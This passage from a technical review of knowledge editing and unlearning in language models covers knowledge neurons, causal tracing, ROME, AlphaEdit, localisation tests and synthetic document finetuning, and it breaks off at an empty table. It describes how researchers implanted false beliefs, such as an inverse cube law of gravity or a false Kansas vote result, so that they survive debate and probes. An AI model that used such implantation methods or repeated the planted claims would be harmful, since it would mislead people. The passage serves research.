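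In the update experiment, the same change to the same neurons deleted nearly half of the old answers but inserted the new one in only about a third of cases. The erasure experiment is harder to compare because it selected neurons in almost the opposite way. To update a single fact, Dai and colleagues discarded any neuron that 10% or more of the facts with the same relation shared. To erase a whole relation, they kept the 20 neurons that its facts shared most often.

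When Niu and colleagues ran the same search for grammar, they found one BERT neuron for the singular "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those", in the same top layers as the neurons for facts. Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

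Niu and colleagues' more damaging finding is that these edits often fail to change the answer as intended. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which the neuron-editing method produced the intended answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that information is concentrated in these neurons, but the rest of the model still determines the final answer.

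Neuron-level editing continued but moved away from this way of choosing neurons. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) uses a different technique to select them and freezes the later layers, on the grounds that a model's general language ability depends on those layers. In BERT, most of the knowledge neurons were in the later layers.

### Causal tracing

Editing methods such as ROME act on a layer rather than a neuron, and researchers usually choose the layer by causal tracing. Meng and colleagues introduced this technique along with ROME to find which of a model's internal vectors carry information about a fact. It takes three runs of the model. In the first, the prompt is unchanged, and the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of, for example, 0.923. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. In the third,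 they keep the noise but copy one vector from the first run into the same position and layer. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, that vector carried information about the city.

As a fraction of the largest possible recovery, the tracing effect is

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

Averaged over many facts, this effect is largest in the early and middle MLP layers, which is why ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 by default. But when Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J for *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they found that for many of them the effect peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. ROME has no trouble editing those facts at layer 6, so a fact's traced location doesn't show where to change it.

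### Injecting, erasing and amplifying in one experiment

Hase and colleagues suspected that tracing might be a better guide to some changes than to others, so they tested five changes. Their example is the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Editing problem | Goal | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Raise the probability of a false answer, such as Sweden | Insertion |
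| Tracing reversal | Raise the probability of whatever the model answers when the subject is noisy | Insertion |
| Fact erasure | Lower the probability of Spain | Deletion |
| Fact amplification | Raise the probability of Spain | Strengthening |
| Fact forcing | Raise the probability of Spain when the subject is noisy | Strengthening in a new context |

Fact forcing has no practical use, but Hase and colleagues included it because it most closely resembles causal tracing. Both use the same noisy input and aim to recover the same answer.

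The researchers used facts that GPT-J completed correctly from CounterFact, a dataset of short prompts, each with a true and a false completion. For erasure, they used only the 489 facts whose true answer had a probability of at least 0.02, because a less likely answer leaves little to erase. They made each change with four methods: ROME on one layer, MEMIT on five adjacent layers, and finetuning on one layer or on five, with a limit on how much each weight could change. They repeated this at nine layers spread through the network and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible change in probability it achieved.

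At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and ROME's success at injection was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then asked how much of the variation in success they could predict from the layer alone, and how much more from adding the tracing effect at that layer. The percentages below are shares of variance explained, first by the layer and then by both together:

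| Method | Injection | Erasure | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 94.7 → 94.8 | 85.7 → 85.8 | 88.0 → 88.0 |
| MEMIT | 67.7 → 67.8 | 92.5 → 92.5 | 90.5 → 90.6 |
| Finetuning, one layer | 75.6 → 75.8 | 64.3 → 64.6 | 38.3 → 39.3 |
| Finetuning, five layers | 77.5 → 77.7 | 69.8 → 70.0 | 42.4 → 43.6 |

Knowing where tracing located a fact barely helped predict the success of any of the three operations. It improved prediction by at most 3.2 percentage points, for fact forcing with five-layer finetuning. Hase and colleagues attribute this gain to the noisy input, because changing the target or minimising instead of maximising made little difference elsewhere. Their conclusion also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, for a second dataset and for a different localisation method. They repeated only injection and forcing on GPT-2 XL, with similar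 results.

Most of the 94.7% in the table probably reflects the difference between the last layer and all the others, because ROME's injection score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Scores at the earlier layers varied too little for tracing to explain much. The choice of layer explained much less of the variance in whether an edit carried over to rephrased prompts, at 28% for injection with ROME, 54% for erasure and 24% for amplification. Tracing explained another two to three percentage points for injection and amplification but almost nothing more for erasure, which is slight evidence that erasure differs from the other two.

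These results also don't show that the three operations have the same best layer. A high percentage means that some layers work much better than others, but it doesn't identify them. Erasure could work best at layer 5 and amplification at layer 21 without changing either column. Hase and colleagues plot success by layer only for injection, so the one experiment that tested all three operations with the same design doesn't settle whether they share a best layer.

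Even for injection, the best layer depends on what the edit is supposed to preserve. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, for instance by making the model describe an island as a university campus. Edits to later layers generally disturbed it less, which would make sense if an early edit alters a vector that many later components use. Edits to earlier layers mostly did better on the other measures. When they averaged all the measures, the differences between layers shrank and the best results came from layers nearer the middle of the network.

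An edit can succeed at a layer where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Hase and colleagues suggest this is because a change in one layer can override information that five or ten other layers have built up. That may be good enough for an insertion, since the model gives the new answer, but it is a problem for a deletion, since the old fact is still in the network.

### Newer tests of where to edit

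GPT-J dates from 2021, and the choice of layer might matter differently in later models. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested insertion on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They edited each fact at every layer with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, to find the best layer for that fact. They then compared the results at those layers with the results of editing every fact in a dataset at the same layer.

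The single fixed layer did nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, their success rates in LLaMA2-7B were 99.95% and 100%. On a dataset of facts from Wikipedia, the rates in Gemma3-12B were 97.9% and 99.9%. The gap was widest on WikiBio, a set of biographical passages, where the rates in Gemma3-12B were 85% and 93%. The layer chosen by causal tracing reached only 68% there. The good layers were largely the same across datasets but were in different parts of the network for each model, so a layer that works in one model, such as layer 6 in GPT-J, can't be assumed to suit another, such as Gemma.

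These results agree with the earlier ones that tailoring the layer to each fact brings little. They are kinder to tracing as an average over many facts, since Datta and colleagues found that it beat choosing layers at random. Their own method did better still. For each layer $L$ it adds up, over a sample of facts, the dot product

$$\nabla_L\,\ell(\text{old answer}) \cdot \nabla_L\,\ell(\text{new answer})$$

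and picks the layer with the largest total. Training on the old answer is strengthening, and training on the new one is insertion. The method therefore picks a layer where a small step that strengthens the old answer would also make the new answer more likely. Some of this overlap may come from the prompt, which both answers share. Still, the fact that the criterion works suggests that strengthening and insertion can draw on the same layers. Datta and colleagues tested only insertion, though, so nobody knows whether these layers are also the best ones for strengthening.

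In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments to test the assumption that finding and changing specific parameters is an effective way to delete unwanted knowledge. They conclude that the assumption does not hold. Separate tests of insertion and deletion, on different models and with different methods, have therefore had similar results.

### Changing the lookup instead of the answer

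Guo and colleagues accept the criticism of causal tracing but not the conclusion that location is irrelevant. Tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, which they argue favours the later extraction components over the lookup stage they wanted to change.

They tested this on 1,567 athletes and the sports they play. To find the lookup layers, they trained a probe at each layer to predict an athlete's sport and chose the MLPs in the layers where probe accuracy rose steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. CounterFact answers don't fall into a few categories, so for that dataset they first identified the components that act directly on the output, and then the MLPs that feed those components. They finetuned only the chosen parts, and gave the lookup, tracing and random selections the same number of trainable parameters.

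One task was to replace the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones. On the prompt format used in training, every choice of components did almost perfectly, much as Hase and colleagues would have predicted. The differences appeared when the researchers asked in other ways, and they averaged the results over the three models:

- **Multiple choice.** When the model had to pick the sport from a list, edits to the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40% more often than any other edits did.
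- **Probes.** After edits based on output tracing, probes on the early layers could still read off the original sport with almost 100% accuracy. After lookup edits they mostly found the new sport, and found it earlier in the network.
- **Relearning.** The researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the original answers, and models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%.

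The relearning result is the most relevant to removal, since retraining on some athletes shouldn't reveal the sports of others unless the information is still in the weights. But in the appendix, Guo and colleagues report that finetuning the whole model, all the MLPs or randomly chosen components was competitive with lookup editing. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that causal tracing was a bad way to choose what to edit than that the lookup layers are uniquely good. On CounterFact, the model relearned no more than 7% of the answers after any edit, so the test could hardly distinguish the methods. The probe results also vary by model. In Gemma-2-9B, finetuning everything or random MLPs did about as well as finetuning the lookup layers.

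All of these were insertions. To test deletion, Guo and colleagues trained the models to unlearn the sport of every basketball player, using the bounded loss instead of a false answer. The table shows accuracy on the basketball players, the other athletes, multiple-choice questions about the basketball players, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Weights trained | Basketball players (lower is better) | Other athletes | Multiple choice (lower is better) | MMLU |
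|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.611 |
| Attribution patching (a faster approximation of tracing) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.985 | 0.196 | 0.595 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.980 | 0.822 | 0.612 |

Deletion guided by attribution patching appeared to work perfectly on the original prompt, but the model still picked basketball 77% of the time when the question listed four sports. The rate was 11% with lookup deletion, which is below the 25% expected from guessing, and 20% with finetuning of the whole model.

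The size of this advantage over whole-model training seems to depend on whether a change is selective or covers a whole category, and perhaps not on whether it is an insertion or a deletion. The advantage was large for edits to 16 or 64 athletes and small for the deletion, which covered an entire sport. In the matching insertion task, which changed the sport of everyone who played basketball, baseball or football to golf, most choices of components also performed about equally, with the lookup layers slightly ahead on multiple choice. These two tasks are the closest thing to a direct comparison of insertion and deletion, and they point to the same layers for both. Guo and colleagues did not test strengthening.

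To see which weights matter for an edit, they also trained a mask on CounterFact that switched off about six million weights in Gemma-7B or a similar model. With no restriction on location, the mask covered 1.3% of the weights in the extraction heads and only 0.10% of those in the lookup MLPs, so the edit fell more heavily on extraction, as they had argued. For causal tracing, however, the shares were nearly equal, at 0.11% of the extraction heads, 0.15% of the extraction MLPs and 0.13% of the lookup MLPs. The label "output-based" describes how tracing picks its components better than where the edit ends up.

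These results conflict less with those of Hase and colleagues than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. Hase and colleagues tested whether the model gives the intended answer, mostly on the prompt used for the edit, and edits to many layers can achieve that. Guo and colleagues tested whether the model can still produce the old answer by another route. ROME's default layer in GPT-J is an early MLP, so ROME may well act on the lookup stage, even though tracing is a poor way to find that stage for individual facts.

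### Facts planted in known weights

All of these studies are limited because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) searches for MLP parameter vectors that encode a concrete concept. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, while removing the vectors directly also removed the associated knowledge. But this search can miss other places where the model stores the same knowledge.

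In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided the search by deciding in advance where the facts would go. They continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could update only that group's weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. Three groups then supplied the facts to delete, and the other three supplied the facts to keep.

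This lets researchers check whether a deletion acts on the weights that the insertion used. Boglioni and colleagues compared random pairs of weights, one that stored facts to be deleted and one that did not, and calculated how often the deletion method had changed the first more. A method that changes weights regardless of whether they store those facts scores 0.5. They also scored the changes in other ways, including by whether they reversed the changes made during insertion, and used each method's most favourable score.

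For email addresses in the smaller model, none of the three methods did meaningfully better than chance. The best was SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimization, at 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which choose particular components to edit, were no more precise even within those components. SimNPO changed different weights from an "oracle" method, which received the true locations and changed only the weights there, but it was almost as effective at stopping the model from giving the addresses.

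In this setting, training wrote a fact into one set of weights, but the changes that successfully deleted it were not visibly concentrated in that set, so deletion did not reverse the insertion. Boglioni and colleagues point out that many different weight changes can satisfy an unlearning objective, so there is little reason to expect training to find the one that undoes the insertion.

The oracle scored 0.915 for precision even though it used only gradient ascent with a retain loss, a method that usually performs poorly. Knowing the right weights made up for much of that weakness. When the researchers later finetuned the models on other people's details, the oracle's model leaked the fewest deleted email addresses, though SimNPO did equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences. Storing a fact in a random 5% of the weights is artificial, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that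 ordinary models may not confine facts in this way. If they don't, there may be no small set of weights for an oracle to identify.

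## What inserting a fact adds

Inserting a false location for the Space Needle counts as successful once the model answers "Paris" where it used to answer "Seattle". A developer can achieve this by directly editing a single weight matrix or by training the model on thousands of documents written as if the Space Needle were in Paris. The two resulting models may answer the same prompt identically but differ in whether they use the new fact elsewhere and how easily they revert to "Seattle".

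### Writing the fact into one layer

AlphaEdit is designed to insert facts, although earlier tests used it for deletion by having it write a refusal. Its input is a sentence with an old and a new object, such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F → 450°F". *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) describes the method in three steps. AlphaEdit first uses causal tracing to choose an MLP layer. It then runs the model to collect the key that the subject produces at that layer and the value that represents the new object. Finally, it changes one of the layer's matrices so that the key maps to the new value.

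The last step is the familiar rank-one update with stricter protection for other facts. ROME keeps the disturbance to stored keys small on average, while AlphaEdit tries to rule it out. Let $K_0$ hold the keys to protect, which the method estimates from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text, and let $P$ be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector at right angles to all of them. AlphaEdit adds $\Delta P$ to the weights instead of $\Delta$. Since $PK_0 = 0$,

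$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the protected keys retrieve exactly what they did before. For a single fact with key $k$ and required change $r$, the smallest such update is

$$\Delta P = \frac{r\,(Pk)^{\top}}{k^{\top}Pk}$$

In the toy memory with the Space Needle and the CN Tower, this gives the same matrix as ROME's covariance term. In a real layer, the protection is again only approximate. The rank of the change grows with the number of edits made at once.

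This works for a fact that fits into one short sentence. Slocum and colleagues wanted to insert longer stories, so they split each story into single claims and had a language model rewrite every claim in AlphaEdit's format. One story was about a 2022 vote in Kansas on removing abortion protections from the state constitution. The claim "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is too vague, because nothing connects it to Kansas. Adding the missing context causes a different problem, because the vector at the subject's last token reflects everything before it. The method therefore attaches the new value to a whole phrase rather than to the amendment. Using more rewrites of each claim did not consistently help.

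### The old answer can return

Changing what one key retrieves leaves the rest of the network unchanged. In one example from *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) used ROME to edit LLaMA3-8B-Instruct so that it named Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name. But when they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same prompt, it answered "Joe Biden" again. They call this superficial editing.

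The experiment tested seven methods with three kinds of prefix. Without a prefix, models edited with the four methods below gave the new answer to every edited prompt. The table shows how often the old answer returned with a prefix.

| Method | Wikipedia summary of the old answer | Old answer repeated | Question naming the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
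| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

Xie and colleagues built this dataset from cases that showed the effect, so the percentages can be used to compare methods but not to estimate how often an ordinary edit fails. AlphaEdit left 88% to 92% of unrelated answers intact, compared with 34% to 52% for finetuning, but the old answer returned more often after AlphaEdit than after finetuning with every kind of prefix. AlphaEdit confines an edit to unused directions, which may protect the old fact along with unrelated ones.

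To find the cause, the researchers ran each edited model with and without the prefix. They copied internal vectors from the run with the prefix into the run without it, one layer at a time. Copying the vector at the subject's last token in the early layers made the new answer less likely. Copying the vector at the final position in the later layers had a larger effect, making the old answer more likely than the new one.

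Xie and colleagues concluded that the prefix weakens the new answer while the early layers are enriching the subject's vector, mostly around layers 5 to 15. The new answer still ranks above the old one there when the vector is projected onto the vocabulary. They concluded that the old answer comes in later, when attention in the later layers brings it to the final position.

To test the second cause, they set the output of selected late attention layers to zero, and the old answer no longer overtook the new one in the copying experiment. They then switched off only the heads whose output favoured the old answer. In the LLaMA model edited with ROME, this lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely than the new one in all three models they tested, whether edited with ROME or MEMIT, so these heads explain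 only part of the failure.

The researchers also looked inside the heads. A singular value decomposition writes the output of a head as

$$z = \sum_i \lambda_i u_i, \qquad \lambda_i = \sigma_i\, v_i^{\top} x$$

where the directions $u_i$ are fixed in the head's weights and the input $x$ determines how much of each one the head adds. Removing the 10% of directions that contributed most to the old answer lowered its probability from 61% to 49%. The same test on Llama 3.2 3B models after unlearning lowered the probability of the supposedly forgotten answer from 54% to 29%. An insertion and a deletion can therefore fail through the same kind of component.

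It is less clear that the heads store the old fact. The prefixes contain the old answer, and attention heads often copy words from earlier in a prompt. A head that copied "Joe Biden" from the prefix would produce much the same results without storing anything about the presidency. Some heads probably do store facts, as Geva and colleagues found. A good control would measure how often the same prefixes make the model get a fact wrong when it learned that fact in pretraining.

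### Training on documents from an invented world

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) leaves it to training to find the weights to change. Slocum and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of documents that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, think of specific documents of each kind, and write them.
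3. Have the model criticise and revise each document.
4. Put a short tag at the start of every document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Finetune the target model on the mixture with the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

The main experiments inserted one claim at a time into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct by training a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices whose product is added to the existing weights. The training data consisted of 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 web pages from C4, a public collection.

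The web pages stop the model from bringing up the claim everywhere. If all the training documents concern one drug trial, the model can reduce its loss by making mentions of that trial more likely in any text. Without the web pages, the model sometimes mentioned the claim in answers to distantly related questions. For example, when asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it wrote a scene containing the trial's results. The bias also appeared in the model's activations. On unrelated web text, the average difference between the activations of the original and finetuned models encoded the inserted topic.

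Training on web pages discourages this habit of bringing up the topic, because the claim doesn't help the model predict them. The tag helps further because the researchers excluded it from the loss, so the model learned to write about the claim after seeing the tag but not to produce the tag itself. The final models still brought up the topic somewhat more than the original model.

The variety of the documents mattered more than their realism. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. This made little difference to how models answered direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents used the claim much more often in indirect reasoning. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones had little effect. Even a notice at the top of each document that it was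 synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false weakened belief in only the most implausible claims.

SDF's advantage over AlphaEdit seems to depend more on the variety of its training text than on the rank of its weight change. The usual adapter had rank 64. A rank-one adapter did much worse after one pass through the documents, but after ten passes it inserted the claims about as well as the rank-64 adapter. However, a LoRA adapter normally changes many matrices at once, so a rank-one adapter is not the same as one rank-one edit to one layer.

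### How far the new fact reaches

Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit and SDF on 24 claims, grouped by how plausible they were to begin with:

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The uprising against Assad in December 2024 failed |
| Events before it ends | 5 | Kansas voters approved the abortion amendment |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
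| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

These classes differ in how much existing knowledge an insertion must overcome. The model has no stored answer about an event after its training data ends, and even unmodified it often preferred the false version because the true events were surprising. The inverse cube law, however, conflicts with what the model learned about gravity.

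For comparison, the researchers also stated the claim in a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it is not an insertion. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the most effective one.

The researchers tested generality with practical tasks, questions about consequences, and rough estimates. For the false claim that bakers should bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, a practical task might be to write code for a smart oven. A question about consequences might concern safety rules in a commercial kitchen, and a rough estimate might concern a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long hot ovens last. Another model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers ignored responses that didn't clearly fit either.

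In one test of robustness, the model was told that its finetuning had included something false and was asked to answer from first principles. In a separate test, a second model argued against the inserted claim for four turns.

| Test | System prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Uses the claim unless it is egregious | Mostly doesn't use the claim | Uses the claim unless it is egregious |
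| Consequences and estimates | Uses the claim | Mostly doesn't use the claim | Uses the claim |
| Warning about false training | Large drop in false answers | Fails | Small drop in false answers |
| Debate | Often retracts the claim | Fails | Mostly keeps the claim |

The difference was clear in a task about a trading algorithm. The inserted claim was that traders are unconsciously drawn to prices based on Fibonacci ratios. The SDF model built this supposed effect into its design and cited the invented research behind it. The AlphaEdit model mentioned Fibonacci price levels, which real traders use, but nothing from the inserted story.

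Prompting seemed to work as well as SDF until the model had to examine the claim. When a system prompt asserted the false Kansas result, the model first answered that the amendment had passed. Asked what was false in that answer, it correctly replied that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. SDF models usually failed to find the error in such tests, and in debates they often defended the claim with details from the synthetic documents.

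Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers inserted six false claims into Qwen3-32B and varied how long it reasoned, up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the false claim and the truth in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it noted that 350°F is the common advice but still recommended the inserted 450°F. SDF had changed which temperature the model preferred, but the old one was still available.

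SDF failed mainly on the egregious claims. It could get a model to use the inverse cube law in physics problems, but the same model identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Plausible claims usually took hold with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, while results for egregious ones kept improving with more. SDF inserted a claim more easily when the original model already gave it some probability. The probability the original model assigned to the false option in a multiple-choice question predicted SDF's success fairly well, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests.

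### Whether the tests measure one thing

Slocum and colleagues call the combined result "belief depth". In the gravity example, the same model applied the law in one setting and rejected it in another, so there is no single answer to whether it believed the law. This conflicts with the term's suggestion that a deeper claim should do better on every test.

Their truth probes raise a similar problem. They trained a classifier on layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, and applied it to the inserted claims. Except for the egregious claims, the probe classed most claims from both SDF and system prompts as true, and the real facts as false. If the probe measured a stable belief, it should have separated the two methods as the debates did. It may instead detect what the model is treating as true in the current context.

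A stricter probe gave a different result. The researchers tested it on 60 topics, made up of 20 false and 20 true claims they had inserted into Llama 3.1 8B and 20 facts they had left unedited. Each time, they trained the probe on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one. It classified most of the false claims as false, but it missed all the SDF claims about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers could not find a linear direction that separated the missed claims from real knowledge.

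If this probe detects an inserted claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it either. Part of the probe's direction matched features for hypothetical scenarios, and part matched features for what is normal or expected. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have picked up their style. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the inserted claim, probably for the same reason.

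A model can also score well by role-playing. When Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true, it scored well on open and multiple-choice questions but badly when told to scrutinise its answers. We therefore can't tell from high scores on direct questions whether a fact was inserted or the model is obeying an instruction. The researchers also finetuned models on conversations in which the system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the models no longer gave the false answer, so training can teach a model to role-play a claim without inserting it.

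Some of SDF's success at indirect reasoning may also be recall. The starting description of the invented world includes consequences of the claim, and the documents spread them across many settings. A model asked about one of those consequences may have been trained on the answer. The insertion would still be useful, but we would learn less from it about how the model connects a new fact to what it already knows.

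### How training makes a new fact usable

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) tracked how four small models, the largest with 1.3 billion parameters, learned new facts. They continued pretraining the models on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, city, degree subject, university and employer. At each checkpoint they looked for a knowledge circuit, a subset of the connections between attention heads and MLPs that could by itself reproduce over 70% of the model's performance on those facts.

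They gave each connection $e$ a share $P(e)$ of the circuit's total importance and calculated the entropy

$$H = -\sum_e P(e)\log P(e)$$

which falls as fewer connections dominate. It dropped quickly at first and then much more slowly, with the turning point at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small and epoch 1 in the two largest models. Ou and colleagues interpret this as a phase in which the circuit forms, followed by one in which training improves the computation inside it. In GPT-2 Small, they fixed the circuit's connections as they were at different checkpoints and tested them with the weights from the rest of training. Connections from after the turning point eventually performed 54% better on average than those from before it.

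More surprisingly, heads that extract an attribute appeared in the middle and deep layers during the first phase, while the lower layers seem to have enriched the subject's vector later, since performance kept rising after the connections had settled. AlphaEdit instead changes what an MLP layer adds for the subject and relies on whatever extraction the model already has. The order that Ou and colleagues found may partly come from their biographies, though, which repeated five relations in fixed templates. The model could therefore learn to extract an employer once and reuse that skill for everyone. A model that already names the cities of landmarks may not need to learn such a skill before it can learn that the Space Needle is in Paris.

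Models also learned new facts faster about people they already knew something about than about strangers. But a model that learns to state a fact may still be unable to use it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026, not the team that studied knowledge neurons) finetuned models on biomedical and academic facts that the models almost never knew beforehand. For example, they taught models that a certain gene is expressed in the embryo and that a certain drug targets this gene, then asked for the drug that targets genes expressed in the embryo.

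After training, Qwen2.5-7B could state 99.6% of the biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of these two-step questions. To test whether the missing information was in the network, Dai and colleagues copied the vector for the entity named in the question from one layer of the model to another. With the most effective pair of layers, accuracy rose to 50.4%. Copying a vector from an unrelated fact gave 19.4%, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the full gain. Asking the model to reason step by step, with no change to its internals, gave 39.0%.

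The most useful vectors came from early and late layers, and they helped most when the researchers put them into middle layers. Dai and colleagues propose that finetuning stores the fact in layers that suit direct recall, while two-step reasoning needs it in the middle layers. More training may not fix this, because the model barely changes once it answers the training questions with near certainty, even if the fact is not available where other computations need it.

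One remedy is an added loss that pulls the entity's vector in a middle layer towards its vector in a later one. This nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions in two smaller Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about 20% in two Llama models, without harming direct recall.

A model can also fail to produce a new fact when only the wording of the question changes. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning a fact from learning to answer different kinds of request. They trained one copy of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on invented capitals written only as statements, and another on the same capitals written in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on new capitals, all written as "The capital of X is Y."

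Both copies completed such statements with 99.5% and 99.7% accuracy. Neither had seen the prompt "- Capital of X:" in training. Given that prompt, the copy trained only on statements gave the right capital 0.0% of the time, and the other copy did so 97.7% of the time. Training the statements-only copy on the new facts for four times as long left its score at zero.

Jang and colleagues traced this to the vector just before the answer. When they replaced the vector from the failing prompt with the one from the statement, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. The opposite swap reduced accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. The vector worked almost as well when it came from a question about another country or about currencies, so it mainly carried information about how to retrieve an answer rather than the answer itself. The failure was less extreme in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose pretraining had probably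 covered more ways of asking.

This could help explain why varied documents matter so much for SDF and why a fact can seem absent when the model has learned it. Jang and colleagues also found that a few examples can help a model retrieve other facts. When they wrote 5% of the new facts in additional request forms, the model answered the list prompt correctly for 38.1% of the facts it had seen only as statements. When they instead reworded the same share of facts as other statements, the figure was 0.3%. Training on some facts can therefore lead a model to give other facts in more contexts, which is a form of strengthening.

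## What strengthening a known fact changes

Strengthening is the least studied of the three operations, perhaps because a model that already gives the right answer doesn't seem to need fixing. Apart from the experiments that amplified knowledge neurons and facts in GPT-J, most of the evidence comes from ordinary finetuning studies that compared training on facts a model already knew with training on facts it didn't. The researchers mostly wanted to know why finetuning makes models hallucinate, so they measured the effect on other facts more closely than on the facts they trained on.

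### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Such a comparison requires finding out what the model knows before training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this by asking PaLM 2, a Google model, each question many times. They put ten different sets of worked examples in front of the question. For each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, and then sorted the facts into four groups:

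| Group | Most likely answer | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some sets of examples | Any | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

Training on a HighlyKnown fact can only strengthen it, and training on an Unknown fact inserts it. Training on a MaybeKnown fact also strengthens it if the model then gives the right answer in more contexts. The model sometimes gives the right answer for a WeaklyKnown fact, but its top answer is always a different one, so training on the fact is insertion by definition.

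Gekhman and colleagues finetuned the model on one group at a time and tested it on facts that were not in the finetuning data. After training on MaybeKnown facts, it got 69.9% of the other MaybeKnown facts right, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts. It answered over 98% of HighlyKnown questions correctly either way. Finetuning on facts the model recalled unreliably therefore helped it recall other facts of that kind.

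Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in Llama models. In each run, they trained LLaMA-3-8B on 1,920 facts from one level of mastery and averaged its accuracy over test facts from all levels. The average was 57.5% after training on facts the model had completed correctly 25% to 50% of the time, 53.9% after training on the best-known facts, and 45.5% after training on facts it had never completed correctly.

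They also restored the original values of the weights that finetuning had changed most. They could undo up to 90% of the updates without lowering accuracy, and accuracy sometimes rose by more than 10%. The size of the weight change therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much knowledge finetuning has added or strengthened.

### What the training costs other facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) sorted facts the same way to separate the harm caused by finetuning itself from the harm caused by learning new facts. They used 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown facts for training, and held out another set of HighlyKnown facts to measure forgetting. The table shows the share of each group that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly after training.

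| Training data | Weights trained | Unknown facts | Trained known facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
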